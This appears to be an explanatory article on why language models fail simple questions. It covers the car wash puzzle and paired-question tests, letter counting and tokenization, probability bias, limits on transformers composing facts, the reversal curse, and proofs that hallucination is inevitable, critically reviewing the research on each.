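A model that learns to choose the option that takes more effort whenever a question looks like a trick will answer "drive" to the car wash question and appear to have understood it. To catch this, a test needs to include questions without the hidden requirement. For example, someone who only wants to collect a gift card from the car wash can walk.

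Li and colleagues built 100 pairs of questions on this principle. In each pair, a small edit, usually a word or two, removes the requirement and reverses the right answer. The researchers kept a pair only if human raters largely agreed on the answer to each version. Ten models answered every question seven times in July 2026, and the table shows five of them. The last column covers the 16 pairs in which some object has to come along, like the car in the car wash question.

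| Model | Right when the requirement applies | Right when it does not | Right when an object has to come along |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100.0% | 81.6% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.3% | 83.3% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99.3% | 88.3% | 96% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.6% | 69.4% | 47% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80.4% | 60.6% | 28% |

Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a requirement that applied, but it followed one that didn't in about 18% of its answers to the versions where the requirement was absent. The human raters did so about 10% of the time, close to DeepSeek V4 Pro's 12%. This comparison somewhat favors the humans, because their ratings also decided which questions stayed in the test. GPT-5.4 made both kinds of error. Its answers left the car at home in about half the questions of the car wash type, and it was the second most likely of the ten models to follow a requirement that didn't apply.

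A correct answer to the car wash question is therefore weak evidence of understanding on its own. Wu and colleagues' test has the same limitation because every task contains a trap, so a model that objected to everything could do well.

### Making the model state the goal first

If a model has the relevant knowledge but doesn't use it in time, making it write down the purpose of the trip before it answers might help. Jo tried this on Claude Sonnet 4.5 with STAR (Situation, Task, Action, Result), a template from job-interview coaching. Jo put the template in the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions that come before the user's question, and ran each version of the prompt 20 times.

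| System prompt | Right answers |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| "Expert advisor" role | 0% |
| Role and facts about the user and the car | 30% |
| Role and STAR | 85% |
| Role, STAR and facts | 95% |
| Role, STAR, facts and further background | 100% |

With the role and STAR alone, the "Task" line in all 17 correct answers was about getting the car to the car wash, while in all three wrong answers it was about getting the person there. This fits how models generate text, because each token depends on the ones before it. Once a model has written "get your car to the car wash", "walk" becomes an unlikely continuation.

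The order can also work against the model, as Jo (2026) found with the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 in *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*. With STAR in the original ten-line prompt, the model answered correctly in all 20 trials, and then in all 100 trials of a repeat. Jo next used the prompt from a real interview-coaching product, which had more than 60 lines and included the same template. The model was right in none of 20 trials with one user profile and in six with another.

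The long prompt contained style rules such as "Lead with specifics", which encouraged the model to put its conclusion first. One response began with "Short answer: Walk." The model then went through all four STAR steps and correctly noted that the car had to be there, but it did not change its answer.

Jo blames the complexity of the prompt. The order of answer and reasoning is a plausible, more specific explanation, but the experiment doesn't isolate either factor. The long prompt differed in many other ways, such as telling the model to play a job candidate. Jo did not test the long prompt without STAR, or Sonnet 4.6 without any system prompt, so it isn't clear how much the template was helping the newer model.

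Wu and colleagues also tried a short instruction to check first whether a task is feasible, and it raised the scores of both models they tried it on. But an instruction like this may just make a model more suspicious. When Li and colleagues told models to list the necessary conditions before answering, Llama 4 Scout's score on their first, unpaired set of 500 questions rose from 51.2% to 57.8%, but its score on the questions where a hidden requirement applied fell from 66.9% to 57.0%. They then tried three such instructions on four models with the paired questions. Only one of the twelve combinations produced a statistically reliable gain, of about four percentage points.

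### Is the question unfair?

Some people blame the question rather than the models. IBM's *The viral "car wash" LLM challenge doesn't mean what you think* quotes a social media user who called it a "Stupid and unclear example." The question doesn't say where the car is. The car may already be at the car wash, or the person may only want to look at the prices. Marina Danilevsky, a researcher at IBM, points out that models have to guess what a user means, because a model that always asked for clarification would drive people crazy.

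Others reply that people get the question wrong too, and they are partly right. Opper had the survey company Rapidata put the same two options to 10,000 people, and 71.5% chose "drive". More than a quarter chose "walk", which refutes Wunderlich's claim that any human instantly knows the answer, though some of them probably tapped a button without thinking. Still, the respondents as a group scored far above the models' 20%, and only seven of the 53 models did better.

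Missing information does not seem to be the main problem, because supplying it did not reliably prevent the error. For Jo's 30% result, the prompt included the facts that the user was at home and that her Honda Civic was in the driveway, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 still recommended walking in most trials. Tang's rental-car question is also hard to misread, since returning the car is the purpose of the trip.

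Stating the requirement helps much more. When Li and colleagues added a clause stating it, Llama 4 Scout's accuracy rose from 80.4% to 96.7% and GPT-5.4's from 91.6% to 97.0%. A clause of similar length that left the requirement out made almost no difference. Users can therefore prevent most of these errors by stating the requirement, but only if they have already noticed that it matters.

The models' explanations are also evidence against the claim that the question is ambiguous. A model that assumed the car was already at the car wash could have mentioned it, but the typical wrong answer was about fuel and the length of the walk.

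### Newer models and the effect of thinking

Models do better on these questions when they write out their reasoning first. Chris Hay, also of IBM, said that the models that failed were typically small or had thinking switched off. In *The Carwash Test, Part II* (May 2026), chorrocks tried a reworded question in the companies' chat apps, with one run per setting. GPT-5.2, 5.3, 5.4 and 5.5 all failed with thinking off, and all but GPT-5.4 passed with it on. The four answers with thinking off were identical word for word, so they may come from a single shared system and shouldn't count as four independent results. Thinking did not help every model, and one Qwen model failed in every mode.

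The original car wash question is losing its value as a test. Danilevsky said that models had already learned it from Reddit, and in a later poll by Opper, Perplexity's Sonar Pro supported its correct answer by describing the test and the usual mistake. Reworded versions and new questions with the same structure are more informative.

On the new questions in Kelly and colleagues' November 2026 test, GPT-6.2 Astra missed only about one try in 45, counting errors of every kind. It therefore answered a familiar version of a question instead of the one asked in at most about one try in 45.

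## Why letters, counting and chained facts go wrong

Models also fail some easy questions that contain no misleading cue or hidden requirement. In their 2024 quiz, Williams and Huckle asked how many times the letter L occurs in "LOLLAPALOOZA". The answer is four, but GPT-4 Turbo answered five. A model's input consists of tokens rather than letters, so it can't count the Ls by pointing at each one, as a person can.

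### Letters inside tokens

Most LLMs use a vocabulary of tokens built by byte-pair encoding, which *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) describes as learning chunks of words from their frequency. The software starts with single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring units in a large sample of text into a new unit, until the vocabulary reaches the planned size. Common words usually end up as one token and rarer words as several. Developers accept this because it is efficient. A token covers about four characters on average, according to *LLMs can't see pixels or characters*, so the model processes about a quarter as many units as it would reading single characters.

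*How many Rs are in the word strawberry?* (2024) shows that GPT-4 receives "strawberry" as the numbers 496, 675 and 15717, which stand for "str", "aw" and "berry". The number 15717 does not encode the two Rs in "berry", so the model can know about them only if it has learned the token's spelling from its training text, for example from typing errors or words spelled out with hyphens.

The split of "LOLLAPALOOZA" depends on the model. Suppose the tokens are L, OLL, AP, AL, OO and ZA. The model then needs the number of Ls in each token, and has to add them up:

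1 + 2 + 0 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 4

If it answers immediately, it must do all this without writing anything down, and a mistake about any one token makes the total wrong.

*Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) proves that this sum gives the right count whenever the tokens join up to form the original word. A vocabulary is finite, so a model could in principle store the count of every letter in every token. Tokens therefore don't make counting letters impossible, but the model has to recall the count for each token and add them up instead of looking at the letters.

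*CharBench* (Uzan and Pinter, 2025) tested how much tokens matter, using seven models and words of four to ten characters. When counting a given letter, the models averaged 77% accuracy, and the best, GPT-4o, reached 89%. The average fell to 32% when they had to give the position of a letter's last occurrence. Counting accuracy had almost no correlation with the number of tokens in a word (−0.05), and a stronger negative correlation with the word's length (−0.21) and the true count (−0.31). For questions about position, accuracy tended to fall as the token containing the letter got longer, as expected if long tokens hide more of the spelling.

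The weak correlation for counting doesn't rule out tokenization as a cause. The models read every word in the test as tokens, so Uzan and Pinter were comparing different ways of dividing words into tokens, all of which hide individual letters. To measure the full effect of tokenization, they would have needed a similar model that reads single characters.

The DEEPSEEK example suggests that tokens hiding a word's spelling is only part of the problem. In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked several models how many Ds the word contains and told them to give just the number. The correct answer is 1, but DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, and Meta AI and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave answers as high as 7. When the word is split into the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K, the only D is its own token, so the model needed only to know that the other three contain none.

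DeepSeek-R1, which wrote out the letters first, got the right answer. This step makes each letter a separate token and lets the model keep a running count in its text. Typing the word with spaces between the letters has much the same effect. The most reliable fix is to have the model write and run a short program, because the program works on the characters themselves. The user, the developer or the model still has to recognise that the question calls for a program.

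Spelling a word out does not always lead a model to a consistent letter count. *Decoder-Hybrid-Decoder Architecture for Efficient Reasoning with Long Generation* (2025) reproduces a model's reasoning about the misspelled word "strawberrry". The model listed all eleven letters and correctly found Rs at positions 3, 8, 9 and 10. It then went back and forth between three and four Rs, and at one point stated that the normal spelling has two, right after writing that spelling out with three.

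The leading models now answer the plain strawberry question correctly, perhaps because developers have trained them on it. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) presents evidence of such training. It also includes screenshots from November 2025 in which ChatGPT 5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini made mistakes on slight variants, such as misspelled or made-up words. The screenshots show only the successful ones among a few attempts to trip the models up, so they don't give an error rate. Small models still do poorly on the task. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), small open models scored close to the 33% expected from guessing, and the Gemma and Qwen models answered "1" to most questions.

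The newest models still read tokens. Willison (2026) reports that seven OpenAI models, from GPT-5.5 to the GPT-6 series, gave identical token counts for all 31 test texts, which suggests they share one vocabulary. Yet GPT-6.2 Astra rarely failed the maths and symbol tasks in Kelly and colleagues' November 2026 test. Letter errors arise because developers feed text to models as tokens, and they are most likely when a model answers without reasoning first. Reasoning has made them rare in the best models without removing their cause.

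### A pull towards probable text

Models miscount whole items as well as letters, and tokenization explains these errors less well. *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026) found that models were 7 to 24 percentage points more accurate at counting lists of random strings than lists of simpler items, although each random string had about four times as many tokens. One Qwen model also tended to give an even number when a list had an odd number of items, and for lists of eleven it answered "12" 85% of the time.

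One might expect a program trained to predict text to prefer certain numbers. *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which GPT-4 miscounted when the right answer was 29, which appears in text much less often than 30. ("Autoregression" here means predicting each word from the words before it.) The Qwen model's preference for even numbers may have a similar cause, but the list-counting paper does not establish that.

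McCoy and colleagues predicted that models would do better when the correct answer was a probable piece of text, even on tasks where probability should make no difference. They tested five models on eleven tasks, including decoding a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of one, "cat" becomes "dbu". To decode a message, the model moves every letter back, and this method is the same however probable the message is. GPT-4 correctly decoded 51% of the probable sentences and 13% of the improbable ones.

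They also expected accuracy to depend on how common the task was and, less strongly than on the answer, on the probability of the input:

| GPT-4's task | What varied | Accuracy, more probable or common | Accuracy, less probable or rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a shift cipher | Answer | 51% | 13% |
| Reverse a list of words | Answer | 97% | 53% |
| Encode a sentence with a shift of 13 | Input | 21% | 11% |
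| Translate into Pig Latin | Variant of the task | 42% | 23% |

A simplified calculation shows how a probable answer can beat the correct one. Suppose a model decodes a cipher somewhat unreliably, so that the cipher text favours the correct word over a wrong one by only 4 to 1. If the wrong word is 20 times as likely in that place in ordinary writing, the combined odds are 5 to 1 in favour of the wrong word. A model that decoded more reliably, with odds of 10,000 to 1, would still choose the correct word. A word's likelihood in ordinary writing therefore affects the answer most when the model is already unsure.

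GPT-4 could do better than the low scores in the table. McCoy and colleagues mostly asked for an answer without any special prompting, and they acknowledge that prompting for intermediate steps can raise accuracy substantially. They claim only that some cases are harder than others for LLMs, and to show that, it is enough to prompt the model the same way in both kinds of case.

The same researchers then tested OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024). Its accuracy on the cipher ranged from 47% for the least probable messages to 92% for the most probable. It did far better than GPT-4 on both, but the gap between them was no smaller. It also tended to write more reasoning tokens when the answer was improbable.

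o1-preview had much less trouble with rare tasks. It formed acronyms from the second letters of words almost as accurately as from the first letters (99.9% versus 100%), although it used far more tokens. Scores this close to perfect can hide a difference between common and rare tasks, so the researchers made some tasks harder. When every word in a list began with "i", the model was better at sorting the list into alphabetical order than into reverse order.

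This bias comes from training on text prediction. By late 2024, further training for reasoning had reduced its harm but not eliminated it. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the bias could affect a model's written reasoning as well as its final answer. They propose running code as a possible remedy, since a decoding program's output doesn't depend on how plausible the message is. Comparable tests of late-2026 models are hard to find. These models' high scores on simple symbol tasks suggest that the bias now rarely causes errors on easy tasks, but it may still do so on tasks hard enough to leave the model uncertain.

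### Two lookups in one pass

Suppose a user gives a model a long family tree, with sentences such as "Ann's mother is Beth" and "Beth's mother is Clara", and asks who Ann's mother's mother is. The answer takes two lookups, and the second can't begin until the first has produced the name Beth. Mathematicians call this function composition. If g gives the result of the first lookup and f the result of the second, the answer is f(g(Ann)).

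Nearly all current LLMs are transformers, which process text in a series of layers. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head takes a weighted average of information from other positions in the text. Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024), in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, proved that a single layer cannot reliably compose two functions, which means looking up a fact in one list and using it to look up another in a second list, if the lists are long enough.

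Their proof involves three people. Grace knows the list for the first lookup, Faye knows the list for the second, and Xavier has to answer the question about Ann. Grace and Faye can send messages to Xavier but not to each other. Grace can tell him "Beth". Faye doesn't know that Xavier needs her entry for Beth, so she must send enough information to reconstruct her entire list. If the list has n entries with n possible values each, there are nⁿ possible lists, and telling them apart takes n log₂ n bits.

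An attention layer is in Faye's position, because it gathers facts for the second lookup before the first has finished. With H heads, d numbers per head and p bits per number, it can pass on H(d + 1)p bits from Faye's part of the prompt. (The extra 1 is for the total of the weights, which the layer needs to compute an average.) If

H(d + 1)p < n log₂ n,

at least two different lists produce the same message, and the layer must give a wrong answer for one of them. When the lists are random, the probability of error is at least R/(3n log₂ n), where R is the number of missing bits.

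A layer with 32 heads, 128 numbers per head and 16 bits per number can pass on 66,048 bits, so the theorem begins to apply when the list has about 5,300 entries. At 10,000 entries, the theorem guarantees an error rate of at least 17%. This guaranteed minimum never exceeds a third, however long the list is.

The result assumes a single layer, and real models have dozens. Peng and colleagues state that their proof does not work for more than one layer, though they suspect that the weakness remains. They add that nearly the same proof applies to a single lookup. If a prompt lists many people's birthplaces and ends "where was Einstein born?", one layer that must answer at the last token faces the same bottleneck. Real models routinely answer questions like that, which shows how different they are from a one-layer model.

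The paper also reports failures by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Bard on very small problems. In one, Jan was born a year after Nancy, and Nancy is seven years older than John. GPT-4 gave the age difference between Jan and John as eight years instead of six. The theorem can't explain this error, because the problem involves only three people and the researchers let the models reason step by step.

Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, extended the result to models with several layers. They proved that a model with L layers cannot carry out a certain chain of L lookups unless it is very large relative to the prompt, while a modestly sized model with L + 1 layers can. This confirms that depth matters, but the limit does not apply at practical sizes. It requires Hdp to be at most n^(2^(−4L)), where n is now the prompt length in tokens. For a two-layer model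 with the dimensions used above, the prompt would need at least 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ tokens, a number with more than 1,200 digits.

Looking inside trained models gives more direct evidence. Mor Geva's group at Tel Aviv University studied prompts such as one asking for the mother of the singer of "Superstition", where both facts must come from the model's training. Communications of the ACM's *Language Models Wrestle with Gaps in Understanding* reports that the models readily found Stevie Wonder, but sometimes too late for the remaining layers to find his mother. Larger models tended to use the first half of their layers to find the first fact, however many layers they had. Geva notes that nothing in training pushes them to find it sooner.

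Writing out intermediate steps removes this bottleneck. Once the model has written "The singer is Stevie Wonder", the name is part of its input, and the next question needs only one lookup. Chen and colleagues prove that even a one-layer model can handle their chain of L lookups if it writes L steps. Peng and colleagues prove that the number of steps must grow for long enough chains, so a short explanation isn't enough for them.

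So chaining facts is hard for a model of fixed depth that has to answer in one pass, and training affects how well it uses its layers. The limit still applies to 2026 transformers when they answer immediately, though the theorems don't show how long a chain must be before they fail. With reasoning switched on, the newest models almost always solved the short logical deductions in Kelly and colleagues' test.

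### Facts learned in one direction

Some facts are hard to retrieve even when the question takes only one lookup. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, found that a model trained on "A is B" often can't answer questions that start from B. They invented facts such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne" and trained GPT-3 on many paraphrases of each, always in the same order. Given a description, the model produced the right name 96.7% of the time if the training sentences had also put the description first, but almost never if they had put the name first. In the second case, it gave the correct name no higher a probability than a random one.

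The models could reverse a fact when it was in the prompt, so they were capable of the logic. The failure arises during training. Learning to predict "Uriah Hawthorne" after "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is" does not automatically change what the model predicts after the composer's name.

The researchers found a similar asymmetry in facts about real people. GPT-4 correctly named a celebrity's parent, such as Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, 79% of the time. When asked about the parents it had named, it identified the child only 33% of the time. This is weaker evidence than the experiment with invented facts, because nobody outside OpenAI knows in which order GPT-4's training data gave the real names. Training to protect people's privacy may also have made GPT-4 less likely to answer.

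"A is B" does not always imply "B is A", since a beagle is a dog but a dog is not necessarily a beagle. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) therefore defines the test using a relation and its proper inverse, such as "is the mother of" and "is the child of". As the title indicates, masked diffusion models, which fill in missing words instead of always writing from left to right, are less prone to the reversal curse.

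Changes to the training data help ordinary models too. In *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026), models trained on facts in both orders did almost equally well in both directions. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, reversed the training text while keeping names and other chosen phrases intact. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, raised a small model's success at reversal from near zero to 50% with a different change to the training data. These results count against the view that left-to-right transformers can never learn to reverse facts, although the small model still failed half the time.

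The effect is much smaller in large recent models. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They first checked whether a model had stored a fact by giving it the original passage up to the missing detail. When GPT-5 couldn't reason first, it correctly answered 82.9% of questions about its stored facts in the original direction and 74% in reverse. Reasoning cut the gap from nine percentage points to two. Real facts often appear in both orders in the training text, which probably explains why the gap is much narrower than in Berglund and colleagues' experiment.

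In multiple-choice form, the reverse questions were no harder than the direct ones. Calderon and colleagues infer that models store the link in both directions but have trouble recalling it. Another possible explanation is that the options let a model use the fact in its original direction. If a question asks which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club and lists Oasis among the options, a model can start from Oasis and check where it first played. Reasoning may help in the same way, by producing candidates to check. Either way, the reversal curse is mainly a product of left-to-right training. It shows most when a model answers immediately, and models in use in early 2026 still had a mild form of it.

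## The proof that every computable model hallucinates

The failures described so far have particular causes, such as tokens that hide letters or familiar patterns that override the question, and developers have made most of these failures rarer. A 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues sets those causes aside and treats a language model as a program that takes in text and outputs text, so it applies to every architecture, training set and prompt wording. The mathematics is sound, but people usually conclude from it that real models will always hallucinate, which requires assumptions that are not part of the proof.

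### A world with one right answer to everything

A function assigns one output to every input. It is computable if some program, given any input, eventually stops and prints the correct output. Addition is computable, but Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can compute the function that takes any program and outputs whether it will ever stop running.

Xu and colleagues treat an LLM as a computable function from text strings to text strings, with no limit on its running time or on the number of training examples. These imaginary models are more powerful than real ones, so anything impossible for them is also impossible for real LLMs.

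They call the set of all inputs paired with their correct outputs the "formal world" of the ground-truth function f. A model learns about this world from a stream of correct examples: (s₀, f(s₀)), then (s₁, f(s₁)), and so on. If hᵢ is the model after i examples, their definition of hallucination becomes

for every i, there is an input s such that hᵢ(s) ≠ f(s).

Although this standard is strict, a model can make any number of mistakes during training and still count as free of hallucination if it reaches a stage where it makes none.

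### The diagonal argument

The proof uses a method that the mathematician Georg Cantor devised to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. It starts with one model and a numbered list of all the possible questions, s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. In this simplified version, every answer is a whole number.

| | s₀ | s₁ | s₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₀ (no examples yet) | **7** | 2 | 2 |
| h₁ (after one example) | 8 | **3** | 5 |
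| h₂ (after two examples) | 8 | 4 | **6** |
| Correct answer, f | 8 | 4 | 7 |

Before training, the model answers 7 to question s₀, so we choose f(s₀) = 8. After training on that example, the model answers s₀ correctly from then on, but it answers 3 to s₁, so we choose f(s₁) = 4. After training on that example too, it answers 6 to s₂, so we choose f(s₂) = 7. At each stage, the model has learned all its training examples but gets the next question wrong.

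The function f contradicts the bold answers on the diagonal. Since the construction goes on forever, the model gets some question wrong at every stage of training. The construction isn't circular, because hᵢ depends only on answers already fixed. The function is also computable, because a program can find f(sᵢ) by training the model on the first i examples, asking it sᵢ and adding one to the answer.

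### Three theorems and a corollary

To deal with many models at once, Xu and colleagues put every training stage of every model into a single list and apply the same trick to the list. This works for any collection of models that a program can list one after another. One such list includes every model whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input, and Xu and colleagues place all existing LLMs in this group. They prove three main results:

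- **Theorem 1.** For any collection of models that a program can list, there is a computable f that every model in the collection gets wrong somewhere, at every stage of training.
- **Theorem 2.** There is also an f that they all get wrong on infinitely many inputs.
- **Theorem 3.** For any single computable model, there is a computable f that it gets wrong at every stage, and one that it gets wrong on infinitely many inputs.

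For Theorem 2, f(sᵢ) must differ from the answers of all the stages listed so far, not just the latest one. The numbers in the table already meet this condition. For example, the correct answer to s₂ is 7, while the three stages answered 2, 5 and 6. As a result, the k-th stage in the list is wrong about every question from sₖ onwards.

Theorem 3 shows that every computable model fails in some world, but the function f that defines that world depends on the model. No single computable f could make every computable model fail, because the program that computes f is itself a computable model and is never wrong about f.

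In an appendix, however, Xu and colleagues prove that if a program can list a collection of computable functions, some model can learn any function in the collection perfectly from a finite number of examples. The model could go through the list and answer with the first function that fits all the examples so far. Each wrong candidate eventually conflicts with an example, so the model ends up with the right one.

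The corollary to Theorem 3 is that no computable model can prevent itself from hallucinating. If one could, it would reach a perfect stage for every f, which Theorem 3 rules out. Xu and colleagues infer that asking a model to reason step by step or to check its own answers cannot eliminate hallucination, where eliminating it means removing every error in every formal world. The corollary does not rule out very large improvements, such as those from written-out reasoning in Kelly and colleagues' tests of Gemini 4 Carbon.

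### From a possible world to the real one

Xu and colleagues conclude that hallucination cannot be eliminated in the real world either, since "the formal world is a part of the real world". This is the weakest step in their argument. Theorem 3 starts with a model and then finds a set of truths that the model gets wrong. In the table, the correct answer to s₁ is 4 only because the model answered 3. But people use a model in a single world, where facts such as Paris being the capital of France don't depend on what the model outputs.

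Bowen Xu (2025), in *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*, raises this objection with an imaginary tester who asks a model for 1 + 1. The model answers 2, and the tester says the answer is 3. After training on that correction, the model answers 3, and the tester changes the answer to 4. Eventually the model answers "I don't know", and the tester marks that wrong too. Nobody could pass this test, so failing it doesn't show whether someone can add.

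The proof also applies to every other computer program, including calculators and databases. Suppose f is the number a pocket calculator displays for each input, plus one. The calculator gets f wrong every time, but that is no reason to doubt its sums. Because the proof applies equally to all programs, it can't show that language models are especially unreliable.

Later papers often omit this qualification. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* builds f by the same method and concludes that for any LLM, however large or well trained, "there will always exist specific queries on which it hallucinates", but the construction shows this only for a world in which f gives the correct answers.

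Turing's argument is a better defence of the conclusion. For any model that always gives the same answer to the same question, someone can write a program that contains a copy of the model and uses it to answer whether this very program will ever stop. The program then runs for ever if the answer is yes and stops if the answer is no. Either way the model is wrong about a real program, without anyone having to invent a strange set of truths.

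So every model that has to answer such questions with yes or no makes at least one mistake. Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*, points out that this follows directly from the work of Turing and Alonzo Church in the 1930s. But few users will ask a model about a program designed to contradict it, and the model could avoid the mistake by declining to answer.

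### What abstention changes

Xu and colleagues argue that their result also applies to models that can decline questions. Once such a model answers a question from outside its training data, one can choose an f that contradicts the answer, so the model will hallucinate "in some formal world". But that world may have false arithmetic. For example, a program that correctly answers 42 to "40 + 2" and declines everything it can't calculate would hallucinate in a world where the answer is 43.

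More usefully, Imamura asks how many questions a system can still answer if it never gives a wrong answer. The systems in his model reply Yes, No or Abstain. A system's coverage is the set of questions it answers with Yes or No.

There is a limit to the coverage a program can achieve. In a formal theory of arithmetic, some statements have a proof, some have a disproof and some have neither. No program that always finishes can reply Yes to every statement with a proof and No to every statement with a disproof, even if it may abstain on the rest. Such a program would separate the provable statements from the disprovable ones, and a classical theorem rules that out.

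A program could search for a proof and a disproof of a statement at the same time and answer when it found one. If the statement had neither, the program would search forever. The programmer could set a time limit and have the program abstain when time ran out. The program would then never be wrong, but it would not answer statements whose shortest proof took too long to find. More computing time would let it answer more of these statements, but never all of them.

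Some subjects do not have this limit. If the theory contains addition but not multiplication, a program can in principle settle every statement correctly. Imamura notes that this does not mean a deployed LLM will do so, and that his theorem gives no error rates. The theorem does show that where the limit applies, a system must either give some wrong answers or leave some questions unanswered, and that it can always avoid wrong answers by leaving questions unanswered.

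### Easy problems and outside help

Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their result "does not account for hallucinations on problems within LLMs' computational capabilities". Those problems include the easy ones. A simple program can count the Ls in "LOLLAPALOOZA" in a few steps, and working out that a car has to be at the car wash needs no long calculation. The theorems therefore don't explain any of the failures in the tests of easy problems.

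In experiments that ended in May 2024, Xu and colleagues asked five models, from Llama 2 to GPT-4 Turbo, to list every string of a given length made from the letters a and b. The number of strings doubles with each extra letter, so a model whose running time grows only as a power of the length must eventually fail. All five failed by length seven, where the full list has 128 strings. Xu and colleagues present this result as consistent with their theory.

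But 128 short strings are very little work for a computer, and Llama 2 failed at length three, where there are only eight strings. The theory predicts failure at some length, which may be enormous, so the failures at these short lengths must have another cause. The prompt also ruled out responding with a script, although a few lines of code would have solved the task.

The researchers also asked the models to return the character at a given position in a string, a task that a model can learn perfectly, according to their theory. None of the five models reliably returned the fifth character when the string had 256 characters or more. Xu and colleagues suggest that the training text had too few examples of counting and indexing, or that the models had not reached their theoretical limits. In either case, better training could help.

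A second restriction, which matters more for agents, is that Theorem 3 covers only models that learn about f solely from examples of inputs and correct outputs. A model that can use a search engine, a database or a calculator gets information about f in another way, so Xu and colleagues call the theorem "inapplicable" in that case. They think such tools could be an effective remedy but leave open how well the approach would scale to real tasks.

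The exemption depends on the tool being right. A model combined with a calculator is still a computer program, so one could construct a new f that contradicts the combination, but the calculator would be wrong under that f. If the tool reports the actual truth, no one can construct a true f that contradicts it. For a working agent, what matters is whether its tools are accurate and whether the model uses them properly, which only testing can establish.

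### Infinitely many errors can still be rare

Xu and colleagues use Theorem 2 to answer the objection that a single error would be negligible, but errors on infinitely many inputs can be negligible too. Suppose users ask question 1 with probability 1/2, question 2 with probability 1/4, and so on, halving each time. A model that is wrong about every question after the twentieth is wrong about infinitely many questions, yet the chance that a user asks one of them is 1/2²⁰, or about one in a million.

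Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, develop this point into a theorem. In their setup, each question must have at least one acceptable answer and may have several. Even a question that mathematicians have proved unanswerable from the standard axioms has an acceptable answer, namely that those axioms cannot settle it.

They begin by strengthening the negative result. There is one assignment of acceptable answers for which every computable model errs on infinitely many inputs. (No program can compute acceptable answers for this assignment, so it does not conflict with the fact that every computable f has a perfect model.) They then define the hallucination probability of a model h as

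HP(h) = Pr(h(S) is not an acceptable answer to S),

where S is a random question from the people who use the model. Their main theorem is that, with a suitable training method and enough data, this probability is very likely to fall below any target above zero. It rests on three assumptions:

- Every answer in the training data is acceptable.
- The training questions and the users' later questions are independent draws from the same distribution.
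- Developers can collect as much data as they need.

They assume nothing about grammar or meaning, and they do not even require the truth to be computable.

The proof uses a crude program that Suzuki and colleagues call the Rote Memorizer. It stores the question-and-answer pairs from its training data. If a question is among them, it returns the stored answer; otherwise it returns an empty string. With enough data, it will have stored nearly every question people are likely to ask, so it will seldom return an empty string.

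The amount of data needed can be enormous. For questions of up to 20 characters, written with 26 letters and a space, their formula calls for more than 10³⁰ examples. They also prove that every training method needs huge amounts of data in the worst case. Below a certain amount, which also grows exponentially with the length of the questions, for every training method there is some world and some distribution of questions in which the expected hallucination probability is at least one half. Real models manage with far less data because they can learn regularities in language that are absent in the worst case.

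Suzuki and colleagues therefore show that the diagonal argument can't explain why a model hallucinates often, since a model can make infinitely many errors and still have an error rate arbitrarily close to zero. If a real model makes frequent errors, the cause must be its data, its training method or the computing power available to it. Their result does not show, however, that anyone can build a useful model that rarely hallucinates.

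They compare such rare errors to those in information theory, where engineers routinely ignore errors whose probability they can make as small as they want. The comparison works for ordinary use but is less reassuring when a single error would be disastrous, or when an attacker can look for the rare questions that a model gets wrong. An attacker's questions do not come from the same distribution as the training data, so the theorem does not cover them.

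### Later arguments for inevitability

Bowen Xu bases his own argument on this assumption about the distribution. He agrees that hallucinations can become rare when future questions resemble the training data. In an "open world", however, new situations and tasks keep appearing, and no finite experience guarantees that old patterns will continue. He borrows Bertrand Russell's example of a turkey that is fed at the same time every day and expects this to continue, until the farmer kills it.

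He distinguishes two kinds of hallucination. In false memorisation, a model contradicts a fact from its training data, and developers can correct this with further training. In false generalisation, it extends a pattern to a new case and gets the case wrong, which he considers inevitable. A second model that checks the answers does not solve the problem, because it has to generalise too. He also does not accept "I don't know" as a general solution, because a system that has learned that 1 + 1 = 2 and that x × 2 = x + x should be able to work out 1 × 2, even if that question was not in its training data.

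This argument is more realistic than the diagonal one because it doesn't need a world constructed to contradict the model. It is the old philosophical problem of induction, as he recognises, and it applies to people as much as to machines. It shows that a learner has no guarantee against error, which is weaker than showing that errors will be common. A system can also generalise where it has good grounds to and abstain elsewhere, as careful people do.

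Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary*, which appeared in the proceedings of the AAAI artificial intelligence conference in 2026, arrange several limits in a hierarchy:

| Limit | Why a model fails | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Diagonal | The truth excludes the model's most probable answer | A request for a sentence that the model is incapable of generating |
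| Uncomputability | No program can answer every such question | Whether a given piece of code will ever stop |
| Information | The answer contains more detail than the model can store | A paragraph from page 78 of *1984*, word for word |

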